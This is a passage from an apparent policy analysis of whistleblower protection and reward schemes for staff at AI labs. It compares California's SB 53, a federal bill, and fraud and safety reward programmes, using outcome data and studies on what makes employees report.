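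The hypothetical engineer is on the violation track, so she gets the presumption, though she would hardly need it given her other evidence. It would help her most if timing were her only evidence. A colleague who had warned of a catastrophic but lawful danger, and whose only evidence was timing, might have to prove the connection without the presumption. Ganz and Koch recommend including both the two-step scheme and a 90-day presumption in any AI whistleblower law.

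Grassley's federal bill apparently adopts the two-step scheme by reference. Legisletter's *S. 1792* describes the bill as borrowing the aviation safety law's whole complaint procedure, including the burdens of proof. If so, the courts' disagreement over "contributing factor" would apply to the bill too. The bill lacks SB 53's temporary court orders. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, proposes adding them wherever there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.

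### One rule, two success rates

The outcome of a Sarbanes-Oxley claim depends heavily on who applies the rule. In his census of early claims, Moberly found that when causation was the only issue, employees won 10.7 per cent of cases before OSHA's investigators and 55.6 per cent before the Labor Department's judges. The next table breaks those figures down by step.

| | Investigators | Judges |
|---|---|---|
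| Cases decided only on causation | 121 | 9 |
| Employee proved a contributing factor | 37 (31%) | 6 (67%) |
| Employer then failed to prove the same-action defence | 13 of 37 (35%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Investigators were harder on employees at both steps. The second row of figures is surprising because the first step is supposed to be easy. The third row is even more surprising because 24 of 37 employers met a standard designed to be hard to meet.

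Moberly attributes much of the gap to how OSHA worked. Congress gave it no extra money to hire investigators who understood securities law. The average investigation took 127 days, although the regulations allowed 60. OSHA's manual illustrated its general advice with the workplace safety law, under which an employer only has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, so an investigator could easily have applied the wrong standard. Investigators couldn't force a company to hand over documents or produce witnesses. Companies, but not employees, had the right to meet the investigator to dispute the findings, and before April 2006 employees didn't always see the company's answer to their complaint.

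A company whose records gave a plausible reason for its action therefore had a large advantage at this stage. In 43.5 per cent of the causation cases that employers won, OSHA found that poor performance explained the employer's action. An investigator short of time can accept the engineer's mediocre review without asking what happened to colleagues with the same review.

Part of the gap must come from the cases, since the judges decided only nine on causation and those were probably unusually strong. But Moberly also compares the investigators' rate with trials elsewhere. Whistleblowers won 63 per cent of California trials in 1998 and 1999, and employees won 39.5 per cent of federal discrimination trials in 2001. Claims that reach trial are also stronger than average, but even the lower rate is nearly four times the investigators' rate, which suggests a problem at OSHA.

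An engineer who sues under SB 53 goes to a California court, where she can demand documents and question her manager under oath. Under Grassley's bill she would start with the Labor Department, whose investigators produced the lower figure. She could therefore lose at first under the federal bill but win under SB 53, with the same evidence and almost identical rules.

### When the report is out of scope

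Suppose instead that the company's framework says nothing about isolating test environments, and that the engineer can't show that the leak creates a catastrophic risk. The email, the review and the six weeks are unchanged. She now loses because the law doesn't protect her report, and the court has to decide that question before it considers why the company dismissed her. The company therefore doesn't have to prove anything by clear and convincing evidence, and it could win under SB 53 even if it conceded that it fired her for the warning.

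She also has the full burden of proving that her report was in scope. The two-step scheme helps her prove the link between the report and the dismissal, but not that she had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic danger. In the earlier worked example, better odds of winning added four times as many reports under the broad law as under the narrow one. Better odds would add no warnings that everyone knows to be out of scope.

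A heavy burden on the employer may make the statute's scope more important. A company that doubts it can prove the same-action defence has good reason to focus on arguing that the report wasn't protected. This would fit the results before the Labor Department's judges, where employers lost most of the few cases decided on causation and won nearly all the others on legal grounds.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* praised an early draft of the act for shifting the burden of proof, because retaliatory intent is hard to prove and an individual has much less power than a company. But it warned that something catastrophic may at first just "look odd", and that people who can't tell whether they qualify for protection will hold back. It also questioned the fear of a flood of reports, since probably only hundreds or a few thousand people are in a position to make one.

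### Whether the burden makes employers settle

Defenders of the narrow law can reply that few claims end in a ruling. If an employer expects to have trouble proving its defence, it will settle, and an employee with an arguable claim may get something even if a court would have found her report out of scope. A heavy burden of proof on employers could therefore make up for some of the law's narrowness. *Lawson* increases the pressure to settle in California because more claims now survive until the employer must choose between settling and facing a jury.

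A little evidence supports this. Among Moberly's claimants, 12 per cent settled at the investigation stage and 18 per cent at the hearing stage, where the burden seems to have been properly enforced. Murray's case also fits, since UBS settled within weeks of learning that it faced another trial. But hearings are expensive whatever the burden of proof, and the employees who asked for them probably had better claims.

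A comparison between laws gives the defenders less support. If a favourable burden produced settlements, employees should do worse under the workplace safety law, where the burden is less favourable. In OSHA's figures for 2018 to 2023, 27.4 per cent of workplace safety claims ended in a win or a settlement, against 20.5 per cent under Sarbanes-Oxley and fewer still for airline and rail workers, who also have the two-step scheme. Only nuclear workers, who brought far fewer claims, did slightly better than workplace safety claimants. Workplace safety claims may be cheaper to settle because they tend to involve lower-paid workers, and OSHA's figures leave out some of the weakest ones. The burden may still have an effect, but any effect is too small to stand out from these other differences.

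Government records don't help much either. According to GAO, the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose staff are covered by the two-step scheme as federal employees, settled 71 retaliation cases in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. The agency that investigates such claims across the government counted 90 settlements over that period, and the department's own whistleblower office had records of only 30 of those. Neither count has a comparison group under a different burden of proof.

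Scope also affects settlements, because a company bases its offer on what it expects to lose. Suppose a defeat would cost the lab $400,000 and the engineer has a 55 per cent chance of proving retaliation. If the law clearly covers her report, the lab should be willing to pay up to $220,000, plus whatever it would save in legal fees. If a court is only 20 per cent likely to find that the law covers the report, the $220,000 falls to $44,000. If the law plainly doesn't cover it, settling saves the lab only the cost of asking a judge to dismiss the claim, so its offer will be small.

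## Rewards compared with protection alone

A whistleblower can receive a reward whether or not anyone retaliated against them. Rewards might therefore bring in reports from people who expect to lose a retaliation claim. Nearly every Sarbanes-Oxley claimant who got a ruling lost. Congress has offered rewards and changed their terms several times, so there is some evidence of what rewards do that protection alone doesn't.

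### Who gets paid, and from what

Under the False Claims Act, as described in the Fifth Circuit opinion *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), the whistleblower files her own suit under seal and serves it only on the government. The government has 60 days, or longer if a judge agrees, to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, she can carry on alone. She typically receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money if the government takes over and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't. With triple damages, $10 million of false invoices leads to $30 million in damages before penalties, and a 20 per cent share of that is $6 million.

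According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before. Suits started by whistleblowers accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the total. Some of the money may never be collected, because the total includes judgments still on appeal, among them $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen (The Anti-Fraud Coalition, *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*).

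A whistleblower has less to do under the SEC's programme, because she sends a tip and the SEC brings the case. She need not be an employee. Her award is 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects. The SEC presumes she should get the full 30 per cent if it expects that to be $5 million or less and she has done nothing that counts against her, such as taking part in the fraud. Otherwise it weighs how much her information mattered and how much she helped investigators.

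In the year to September 2026, the SEC made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million, up from 48 awards and about $60 million the year before, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The average award was $2.4 million, but few people receive close to that. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*, written partway through the same year, counted $88 million awarded to 25 people. Three of them received a combined $77 million, and 14 received less than $500,000 each.

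### The challenge to private suits

Some constitutional lawyers have always found it odd that a private citizen can sue on behalf of the United States. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed, holding that a whistleblower who does so acts as a government officer without having been appointed as the Constitution requires.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, the court found that a whistleblower is not an officer because she holds no continuing position. Her role lasts for a single case, brings a one-off payment and belongs to her personally. The court did not decide whether she also wields too much government power. It sent the defendants' remaining arguments back to the trial judge, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality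 of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Those arguments rest on the clauses that give executive power to the President and require him to see that the laws are carried out.

Two other appeals courts have the same question before them. The Third Circuit heard the Janssen case in March 2026 and then referred it to mediation. The Fifth Circuit upheld private suits in 2001, but two of its judges have recently expressed doubts. Three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against these suits, but the Court declined to take up the question in May 2026. The Justice Department is defending the suits.

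These arguments don't affect the SEC's programme, in which the government decides whether to sue. They concern the powers of the federal executive, so they wouldn't apply to a reward under California law either. They would all apply to a federal AI statute that let engineers sue on the government's behalf.

A more practical limit of private suits, for anyone worried about safety, is that the government, as the paying customer, can end them. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, which ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and she sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government first declined to take part, then stepped in to end the case. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden it with litigation. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It also upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claim, holding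 that she had not adequately pleaded it. Whatever its merits, her scientific complaint had to go to court as a claim that the government had paid false invoices.

### Whether money exposes more fraud

For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) read the histories of 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets above $750 million between 1996 and 2004 to find who first exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

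The paper then compared health care with other industries. Health-care companies get much of their money from the government, so their staff can often use the False Claims Act, while staff in most other industries usually can't. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health-care frauds and 14 per cent of the others. Whistleblowers in the sample who won such suits collected $46.7 million on average. Those figures strongly support rewards, particularly because most of the employees identified in the paper had lost their jobs or seen their duties change for the worse after speaking up.

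The health-care figure represents only roughly ten frauds. If employees exposed 17 per cent of frauds overall, 41 per cent in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere, then health care supplied about a ninth of the cases. Health care also differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards. A billing clerk can copy the records that prove an overcharge, and she may care more about patients than a bond trader cares about shareholders.

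The same sample allows a rough test of protection alone, because Sarbanes-Oxley took effect in 2002, partway through the period. Employees' share of the discoveries was no higher afterwards. That fits Moberly's finding that few claimants won, but the sample ends only two years after the law began. Employees could also have reported more fraud without their share rising, if auditors and regulators found more too.

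*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of rewards. It examines about 5,000 False Claims Act suits, using federal appeals court rulings that, at different times, made a whistleblower's expected reward larger in some parts of the country than in others. Where the expected reward rose, whistleblowers filed more suits. The Justice Department investigated the suits for longer and took over a larger share of them, and more ended in settlement.

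If larger rewards had mostly attracted opportunists, we would expect the department to have taken over a smaller share of the suits. This is the best field evidence that rewards bring in more information and that the information is good. Its one weakness is that a ruling that makes a whistleblower more likely to be paid may also make her suit harder to dismiss, and companies settle more readily when that happens, even if the information is no better.

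Neither paper measures the frauds that companies decide not to commit. Berger and Lee (2022) tried to measure this deterrence in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Some listed companies were already exposed to whistleblower suits under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the new federal rewards changed less for them. Compared with that group, the companies newly exposed to rewards became roughly 12 to 22 per cent less likely to commit accounting fraud. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection from retaliation, so this estimate reflects both changes. But Sarbanes-Oxley had already protected employees at both groups of companies for eight years, so the rewards probably account for a good part of the decline.

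### Programmes that changed their terms

Four federal programmes once left the size of the reward to a judge or an official, and later guaranteed a minimum. Each change is a rough test of how much a guarantee matters.

| Programme | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act, changed in 1986 | Up to 10 or 25%, no minimum | 15–30% |
| Securities fraud, changed in 2010 | Up to 10% of penalties, insider trading only, no minimum | 10–30% of all sanctions, any securities violation |
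| Tax evasion, changed in 2006 | Discretionary, with a cap | 15–30% when more than $2 million is in dispute |
| Money laundering, changed in December 2022 | Up to 30%, no minimum and no dedicated fund | 10–30%, paid from a dedicated fund |

The securities programme shows the largest contrast. In the 20 years before Dodd-Frank, the SEC paid five people less than $160,000 in total for tips about insider trading. In its first full year under the new terms it received about 3,000 tips, and it now pays out a thousand times the old total in a single year. But Congress widened the range of subjects when it raised the reward, so we can't tell which change mattered more. The False Claims Act has the same problem, because the 1986 amendments introduced protection from retaliation along with larger rewards. Whistleblowers filed only about 30 suits under the Act in 1987.

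The tax programme is more useful because for 13 years it paid whistleblowers without protecting them from retaliation. Congress guaranteed them a share of the proceeds in 2006 but didn't outlaw retaliation against them until 2019. In 2008 the tax authority's new whistleblower office received nearly 500 submissions that seemed to meet the $2 million threshold, naming more than 1,200 taxpayers. Weak records from the old scheme make it hard to say how large an increase that was, but many people were evidently willing to report large sums without that protection. The best known of them, the Swiss bank employee Bradley Birkenfeld, went to prison for his own part in the evasion he reported and received $104 million in 2012.

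A large tax whistleblower award typically takes about a decade to arrive, so an employee who loses her salary in the first month after reporting can't use it to pay rent. For anyone without savings, a reward is therefore a poor substitute for protection, even if its expected value is higher.

The money-laundering programme suggests that a guaranteed minimum award matters. When the programme began in January 2021, the law allowed awards of up to 30 per cent but set no minimum, and payment depended on Congress setting money aside. Whistleblowers' lawyers complained that they couldn't advise clients to risk a career in banking on those terms, and two years later Congress added a 10 per cent minimum and a fund to pay awards. By early 2024, the Treasury unit that runs the programme had received about 270 tips. That is a small fraction of what the SEC received in its first full year, but far more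 people witness securities fraud than money laundering, and the 270 include a year under the better terms.

### Money and conscience

A reward might also deter people from reporting, an effect psychologists call crowding out. Someone who would have reported a danger because it was right may not want to look as if she did it for the money, or may start to treat the decision as a financial one and find the reward too small.

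Feldman and Lobel (2010) compared rewards with other legal incentives in *The Incentives Matrix*, using surveys of more than 2,000 American employees. Participants read about illegal conduct at a company and said how likely they would be to report it. Some versions offered protection, some imposed a duty to report or a fine for silence, and some offered a small or a large reward. Rewards worked best when the wrongdoing didn't much offend participants. When they considered it grave, a small reward could make them less willing to report than no reward, but a large one overcame this effect. Participants also tended to think that money would sway other people more than themselves.

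These were answers to a hypothetical question, and people may well understate how much money would influence them. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment with real money. A manager could break the rules to benefit the firm at the expense of participants representing the public, and employees could report it at a cost to themselves. Rewards made reporting considerably more likely. In some versions, members of the public could express approval or disapproval of the whistleblower, and the reward didn't noticeably weaken the effect of that judgement.

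The prospect of being judged encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm the fraud was doing and discouraged it when they didn't. Early warning signs at an AI lab nearly always fall into the second case, because outsiders, and often colleagues, can't yet see any harm. An engineer who reports a leaky test environment may expect to look disloyal or hysterical, and a reward at least gives her something to weigh against that.

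The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that substantial money increases reporting, and Feldman and Lobel's warning is mainly about small sums and serious wrongs. Unfortunately, rewards paid from SB 53's penalties would fit that description.

### Weak tips, delay and going over the company's head

Critics of rewards expect them to flood investigators with worthless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025 and made only 48 awards. But two people sent about 12,000 of those tips. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, so everyone else's tips rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000. The SEC permanently barred five people that year for repeated frivolous claims. Most tips still come to nothing, but an office can filter out two people who send thousands of them, and Dey and colleagues' findings suggest that the extra reports attracted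 by rewards are no worse than the rest.

Rewards may also encourage a whistleblower to wait while the wrongdoing grows. If a company overbills the government by $1 million a month, triple damages add $3 million for each month, and at a 20 per cent share the employee's reward grows by $600,000 every month she says nothing. Both programmes discourage delay. The False Claims Act pays only the first person to file a suit on the same facts, and the SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in 2025. Those cases show that delay happens, but nobody knows how many other whistleblowers would have reported sooner without a reward. The thresholds add to the incentive to wait, since a fraud too small to produce $1 million in sanctions earns no reward until it grows.

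Rewards might also tempt staff to go straight to the government, although about four in five insiders who won SEC awards had first raised the problem at work. The SEC's rules encourage internal reporting. If an employee tells her company first and the SEC within 120 days, the SEC dates her tip from the day she told the company, so she doesn't lose her place in the queue. In 2025, the SEC reduced no awards for whistleblowers' interference with a company's internal reporting system. But these figures cover only people who won awards, and accounting complaints did become a smaller share of hotline reports after Dodd-Frank.

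Reporting internally first matters more for safety problems than for fraud, because a manager can fix a leaky test environment the same day and a regulator can't. It would also be awkward to pay safety researchers a bounty for finding what their employer already pays them to find. The SEC's rule for compliance and audit staff is a workable model. It generally pays them only if they raised the problem internally and then waited 120 days, or if waiting would have risked serious harm to investors. An AI programme could copy the rule with a much shorter wait.

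### What a share of SB 53's penalties would be worth

All these programmes pay a share of money that a court or an agency recovers, so rewards cover only violations that end in a payment. In 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had saved investigators a great deal of time, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money from the wrongdoer. The amount that rewards are based on also changes from year to year. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the year to September 2026, and $235 million of that counted as already satisfied by another case.

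SB 53 offers no rewards. If California paid whistleblowers the SEC's percentages of SB 53's penalties, which reach at most $1 million per violation, a maximum penalty would earn a whistleblower between $100,000 and $300,000. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, so that reward would equal between about nine weeks' and six and a half months' pay. If California also copied the SEC's rule of paying only when sanctions exceed $1 million, a single violation would never earn a reward.

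Several violations could add up to a larger fine, and a company that breaks its framework once has often broken it repeatedly. But the whistleblower must also consider that the state may never impose a penalty. If she puts the chance of a fine at 20 per cent, the fine would have to be about $9.3 million for a 30 per cent share to match one year's median pay in expectation, or about $28 million for a 10 per cent share.

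Even small rewards can increase reporting where legal protection is nearly worthless. In the earlier example of a thousand engineers with a narrow law and a 5 per cent chance of winning a retaliation claim, 505 reported. Adding a 20 per cent chance of a $300,000 reward, worth $60,000 on average, would raise that to 580, a gain five times as large as the one from widening the law's scope. If the money crowded out other motives by making every engineer value the warning less for its own sake, their personal valuations would have to fall by about 15 per cent before the reward reduced reporting overall. For a token reward worth $10,000 on average, a fall of 2 or 3 per cent would be enough.

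The extra 75 reports all concern violations. An engineer who sees a danger that is lawful and short of catastrophe would get no reward for reporting it, because there is no penalty to share. If she reports a problem early enough for the company to fix it, there may be no violation at all. A programme that pays from penalties therefore pays less for warnings that prevent damage than for those that come after it.

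A reward could even reduce early warnings. If staff came to think that only the reports the state pays for are worth making, and so valued unpaid warnings 5 per cent less, 479 engineers in the example would report a lawful danger instead of 505. No experiment seems to have tested whether rewards for one kind of report discourage another.

Existing federal programmes might pay AI staff more. The Justice Department uses the False Claims Act against contractors who knowingly break the government's cybersecurity requirements, so an engineer might have a suit worth millions if their lab sold models to a federal agency and lied about the models' security. The SEC might pursue a lab that misled investors about its safety record. These cases would depend on what the company told its customers and investors, so an engineer would receive nothing for reporting a danger that the company had described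 honestly.

The motor industry offers a closer precedent. Since 2015, federal law has offered rewards to its employees for reporting serious safety defects, again at 10 to 30 per cent of sanctions above $1 million. In 2021 the programme paid a former Hyundai engineer, Kim Gwang-ho, more than $24 million, the full 30 per cent of what the government had collected over how the company and its affiliate handled engine defects. This reward for a safety warning was enough to replace most people's career earnings. An award that large was possible because the penalties reached tens of millions of dollars, and because carmakers have a legal duty to recall defective vehicles promptly.

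### A proposal for an AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, make the fullest argument for paying AI whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, and the most common subjects are fraud and safety violations. They recorded 58 details about each case from interviews and press reports, which took 1.5 to 3 hours per case.

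At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives. At least a third also bore a grudge, and 27 per cent had some financial motive. Money might have been the whole explanation in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who exposed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information). At least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and a similar share had feared retaliation.

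Beri and Baker nonetheless recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any sanction, at the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent or higher. They point out that only four of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample used a procedure that could have paid them, so the sample is little evidence of how rewards affect reporting. They rely instead on other research, including theoretical work by Givati, which finds that the best reward rises with the company's gain from breaking the law and the whistleblower's loss from reporting it. Both are probably very high in AI. The reward must stay below the sanction, or the whistleblower and the company could stage a violation and share the profit.

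On whether rewards crowd out moral motives, they cite a review by Wallmeier that found conflicting experimental results. They also cite interviews with 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. These people named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although they stood to gain a lot of money. That is some reassurance that financial rewards and moral motives can coexist, but people who have just received a large payment have every reason to describe themselves this way.

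Beri and Baker's sample can't support firm conclusions about what makes people report, because everyone in it reported, and successfully enough to become famous. They acknowledge this, and that they have no comparison group of employees who saw the same things and stayed quiet, though they looked for evidence about such colleagues where they could. Their recommendations on staffing and advice have a firmer basis, because they address a problem that also dominates the federal surveys, the belief that nobody will act. They want an office with enough people to read its tips, and perhaps a service to advise worried employees on whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. That advice would help an engineer who is unsure whether a concern meets SB 53's threshold, whatever reward the office paid.

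Like the SEC, the proposed office would look for violations. Beri and Baker describe its purpose as uncovering companies that don't comply with AI rules, so it would also miss dangers that break no rule, unless the rules became more specific.

### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

An AI programme that rewarded early warnings would need money that doesn't depend on the outcome of each case. The SEC pays its awards from a fund of penalties paid by past wrongdoers, which held about $319 million in September 2025. A similar fund for AI could pay for warnings that never led to a fine, but it would be empty until the state had fined someone, and at $1 million a violation it would grow slowly.

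Larger fines would make rewards affordable. Ganz and Koch want fines for retaliating against AI whistleblowers to be a proportion of the company's revenue, with the money ideally going to the person harmed. They don't recommend rewards for information, but fines set this way could fund them. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a 1 per cent fine would be $50 million, and a 10 per cent share of that would equal nine years' median pay at Anthropic. Companies would fight such fines hard, and Beri and Baker worry that introducing a very generous programme all at once could make the industry more opposed to other regulation.

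A yearly levy on large developers would raise money whether or not anyone was found guilty. If ten companies each paid $1 million, a negligible sum for them, the office could make 20 awards of $500,000 a year. Public money would also work, but the money-laundering programme shows the risk of relying on Congress to provide it each year.

The harder problem is deciding what a prevented harm was worth. In the existing programmes, a fine pays for the reward and also proves that the information was right. Without a fine, an official would have to judge how serious a weakness was, and would receive claims from everyone who believed they had found a serious one. Software companies already make such judgments on a small scale when they pay outsiders fixed sums, graded by severity, for reporting security flaws before anyone exploits them. This works because an engineer can check that the flaw exists.

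Many early warning signs at AI labs can be checked in the same way. An inspector can confirm that a test environment leaks without estimating the chance of a billion dollars in damage. An office could pay whistleblowers a fixed sum when an inspector confirms the weakness, or when the company fixes it after a report, without forecasting casualties. California officials proposed independent testing in November 2026, which would at least provide people able to do the checking.

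## How far the evidence carries over to AI labs

Nearly everything that researchers have measured about whistleblowing concerns fraud, waste or workplace safety. Using it to predict what will happen at an AI lab takes an argument in three steps:

1. Under the older laws, people reported less when a report was likely to cost them more, and the law's scope was part of that cost.
2. Staff at AI labs are in the same position in the ways that matter.
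3. So a law that protects warnings of lawful danger only when the danger is catastrophic will lose early warnings at AI labs.

There is good evidence that cost matters, but less that scope does. Step 2 is the new assumption, and it depends on whether cases at AI labs share four features of most fraud cases: a defined wrong, a regulator with power to act, money to recover, and records that prove the case.

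### What fraud cases have and AI warnings often lack

An accountant who finds an invoice for a sale that never happened knows that someone has done something wrong, even if she isn't sure which statute covers it, but an engineer with a worrying test result often can't say that anyone has. SB 53 helps by making it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, but only where the framework makes definite commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as pausing development. Plans for loss of control, the kind of failure behind the Hugging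 Face incident, were especially thin.

These scores cover what companies had written before SB 53 took effect. A company may do more than it writes down, but under the act staff can hold it only to what it wrote.

The second feature, a regulator with power to act, is only partly present. When higher unemployment benefits led workers to file more safety complaints, the regulator recorded more violations because its inspectors could enter factories. California's Attorney General can act when a company violates its own framework, but has no clear power over a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, suggest a partial remedy. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services specify the details of companies' risk assessments, and detailed requirements would also give staff something definite to report.

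Whistleblowers have little money to recover because SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is small relative to the labs' revenue, and offers no rewards.

AI labs have plenty of records. Engineers log their tests, and a leak in a test environment can usually be reproduced. It is harder for an engineer to take those records out of the company. OpenAI's internal policy treats taking documents outside its systems as misconduct "unless protected by law", so an engineer who doubts that the law covers her warning also has reason to doubt that she is allowed to keep the evidence for it.

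The older evidence therefore applies well to an engineer who can show from the logs that managers broke a specific promise. It applies much less well to an engineer warning of a danger that breaks no law and hasn't yet caused harm, which is the kind of warning the catastrophic threshold is most likely to exclude.

### Judging a risk that has no track record

AI risks are new and uncertain, which should make it harder to judge whether a problem meets a reporting threshold. Civil servants already worried that a problem might not be serious enough to report, even though most of what they saw was waste, which is fairly easy to measure in money. Engineers have no accident statistics showing how often a model that escapes its test environment goes on to cause a disaster.

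None of the 12 AI companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored as high as 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without a way to measure them. If companies with whole teams working on the subject haven't said what chance of catastrophe is too high, a single engineer who estimates that chance at 2 per cent can hardly predict whether a court would find it "material".

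The novelty of AI risks also helps whistleblowers. Many people at the labs think catastrophic risk is substantial, and a company would struggle to call a belief unreasonable when half its safety team holds it. The law may therefore protect more of these warnings than staff expect, but that only helps if they know about it.

### Equity, visas and a small field

Employees dismissed from frontier labs can lose equity as well as salary. According to self-reported figures that Ganz and Koch cite, a typical Anthropic engineer earns roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity, and she generally loses any unvested equity if she loses her job. No whistleblower statute expressly covers equity, though Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a successful claimant recover it.

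The example of a thousand engineers put the cost of losing a job at $400,000. The table shows the possible effect of varying that figure while keeping everything else the same, including a 50% chance of winning if the law covers the report.

| Cost of losing the job | Report with no protection | Report under the narrow law | Report under the broad law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 500 | 550 | 700 |
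| $600,000, and a court would award all of it | 250 | 325 | 550 |
| $600,000, but a court would award only $400,000 | 250 | 300 | 450 |
| $100,000, because another employer hires her quickly | 875 | 888 | 925 |

Another $200,000 of lost equity halves the number of people who would report without protection. If courts repay the equity, the gap between the broad and narrow laws also grows from 150 reports to 225, so scope matters more when people have more to lose. If courts don't repay it, the gap stays at 150 and fewer people report under either law.

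Equity can also make it easier for people to speak up. Someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose her job, so the deterrent should be strongest for newer staff whose shares haven't vested.

Employees on work visas risk losing their right to stay in the country if they are fired. Ganz and Koch say non-citizens make up a large proportion of the AI workforce but give no figure. A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. OSHA's investigations of early Sarbanes-Oxley claims took 127 days on average, so even a winning claim would have come too late for her. A quick court order restoring her job would help, and SB 53 allows one on a showing of reasonable cause. But a court can make that order only if the act covers her report, so the act's scope matters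 more to her than to a colleague who is a citizen. Ganz and Koch want whistleblowers who make the same showing to get temporary permission to stay.

The field is also small, with only a handful of companies training the most capable models, so a reputation for going to the authorities could follow an engineer from one to the next. This probably deters some people, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. The law can do least about this deterrent, because a rival company that decides not to interview someone leaves no evidence of why.

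### Reasons the labs might do better

Some differences work against the prediction. Companies compete hard for skilled AI staff, so losing a job could cost an engineer less. In the last row of the table, where the loss is only $100,000, most engineers report regardless of the law, and the broad law produces only about 38 more reports than the narrow one.

xAI dismissed the engineer Devin Kim in September 2025, and less than nine months later he became president of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His case is encouraging, but he was a senior engineer and his new employer focuses entirely on AI risk. A non-profit probably can't match a lab's equity, and a junior engineer on a visa has fewer options.

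Employees should also find it easier to raise a concern that their colleagues share. Thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter, and Axios found many at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubted that their companies' strongest models were safe to release. In most fraud cases, by contrast, the whistleblower's colleagues are either involved or unaware. Sharing a concern can also discourage reporting, because each person may assume that someone else has already told management. Worried staff may instead quit, leaving the company with fewer people who would notice the next problem.

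Finally, labs publish some of their own safety failures, which leaves less for a whistleblower to reveal. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face incident but, according to the Attorney General, did not disclose most of its other losses of control. A company's own disclosures therefore replace only the staff warnings about failures it chooses to publish.

### What lab insiders have said

Most of the little direct evidence from inside the labs comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded. Ganz and Koch report that every respondent to one AIWI survey was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns, but they don't say how many people answered. A unanimous result usually means a small or one-sided sample, and people who answer a whistleblower support group's survey are likely to be more worried than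 their colleagues. The result also seems to predate California's suit against OpenAI, which may have raised expectations, and the arrival of the AI expert the Attorney General's office had said it was hiring. Still, it is consistent with what civil servants have said since 1980 about reports leading nowhere.

AIWI also interviewed current and former lab staff, including contractors. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, says a large share didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system, but again gives no numbers. One insider wrote that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing, which would defeat much of its purpose.

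Most federal employees also knew little about their rights, so this evidence does not make AI staff look unusual. But it does suggest that SB 53's threshold is not yet the main obstacle.

An anonymous survey by AIWI and Coventry University may provide better data. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and was still collecting answers in June 2026. It covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. It also includes trivia that only insiders should know, to screen out impostors. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so the data may not allow comparisons between companies, and AIWI says it doesn't intend to make them.

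### What the companies promise

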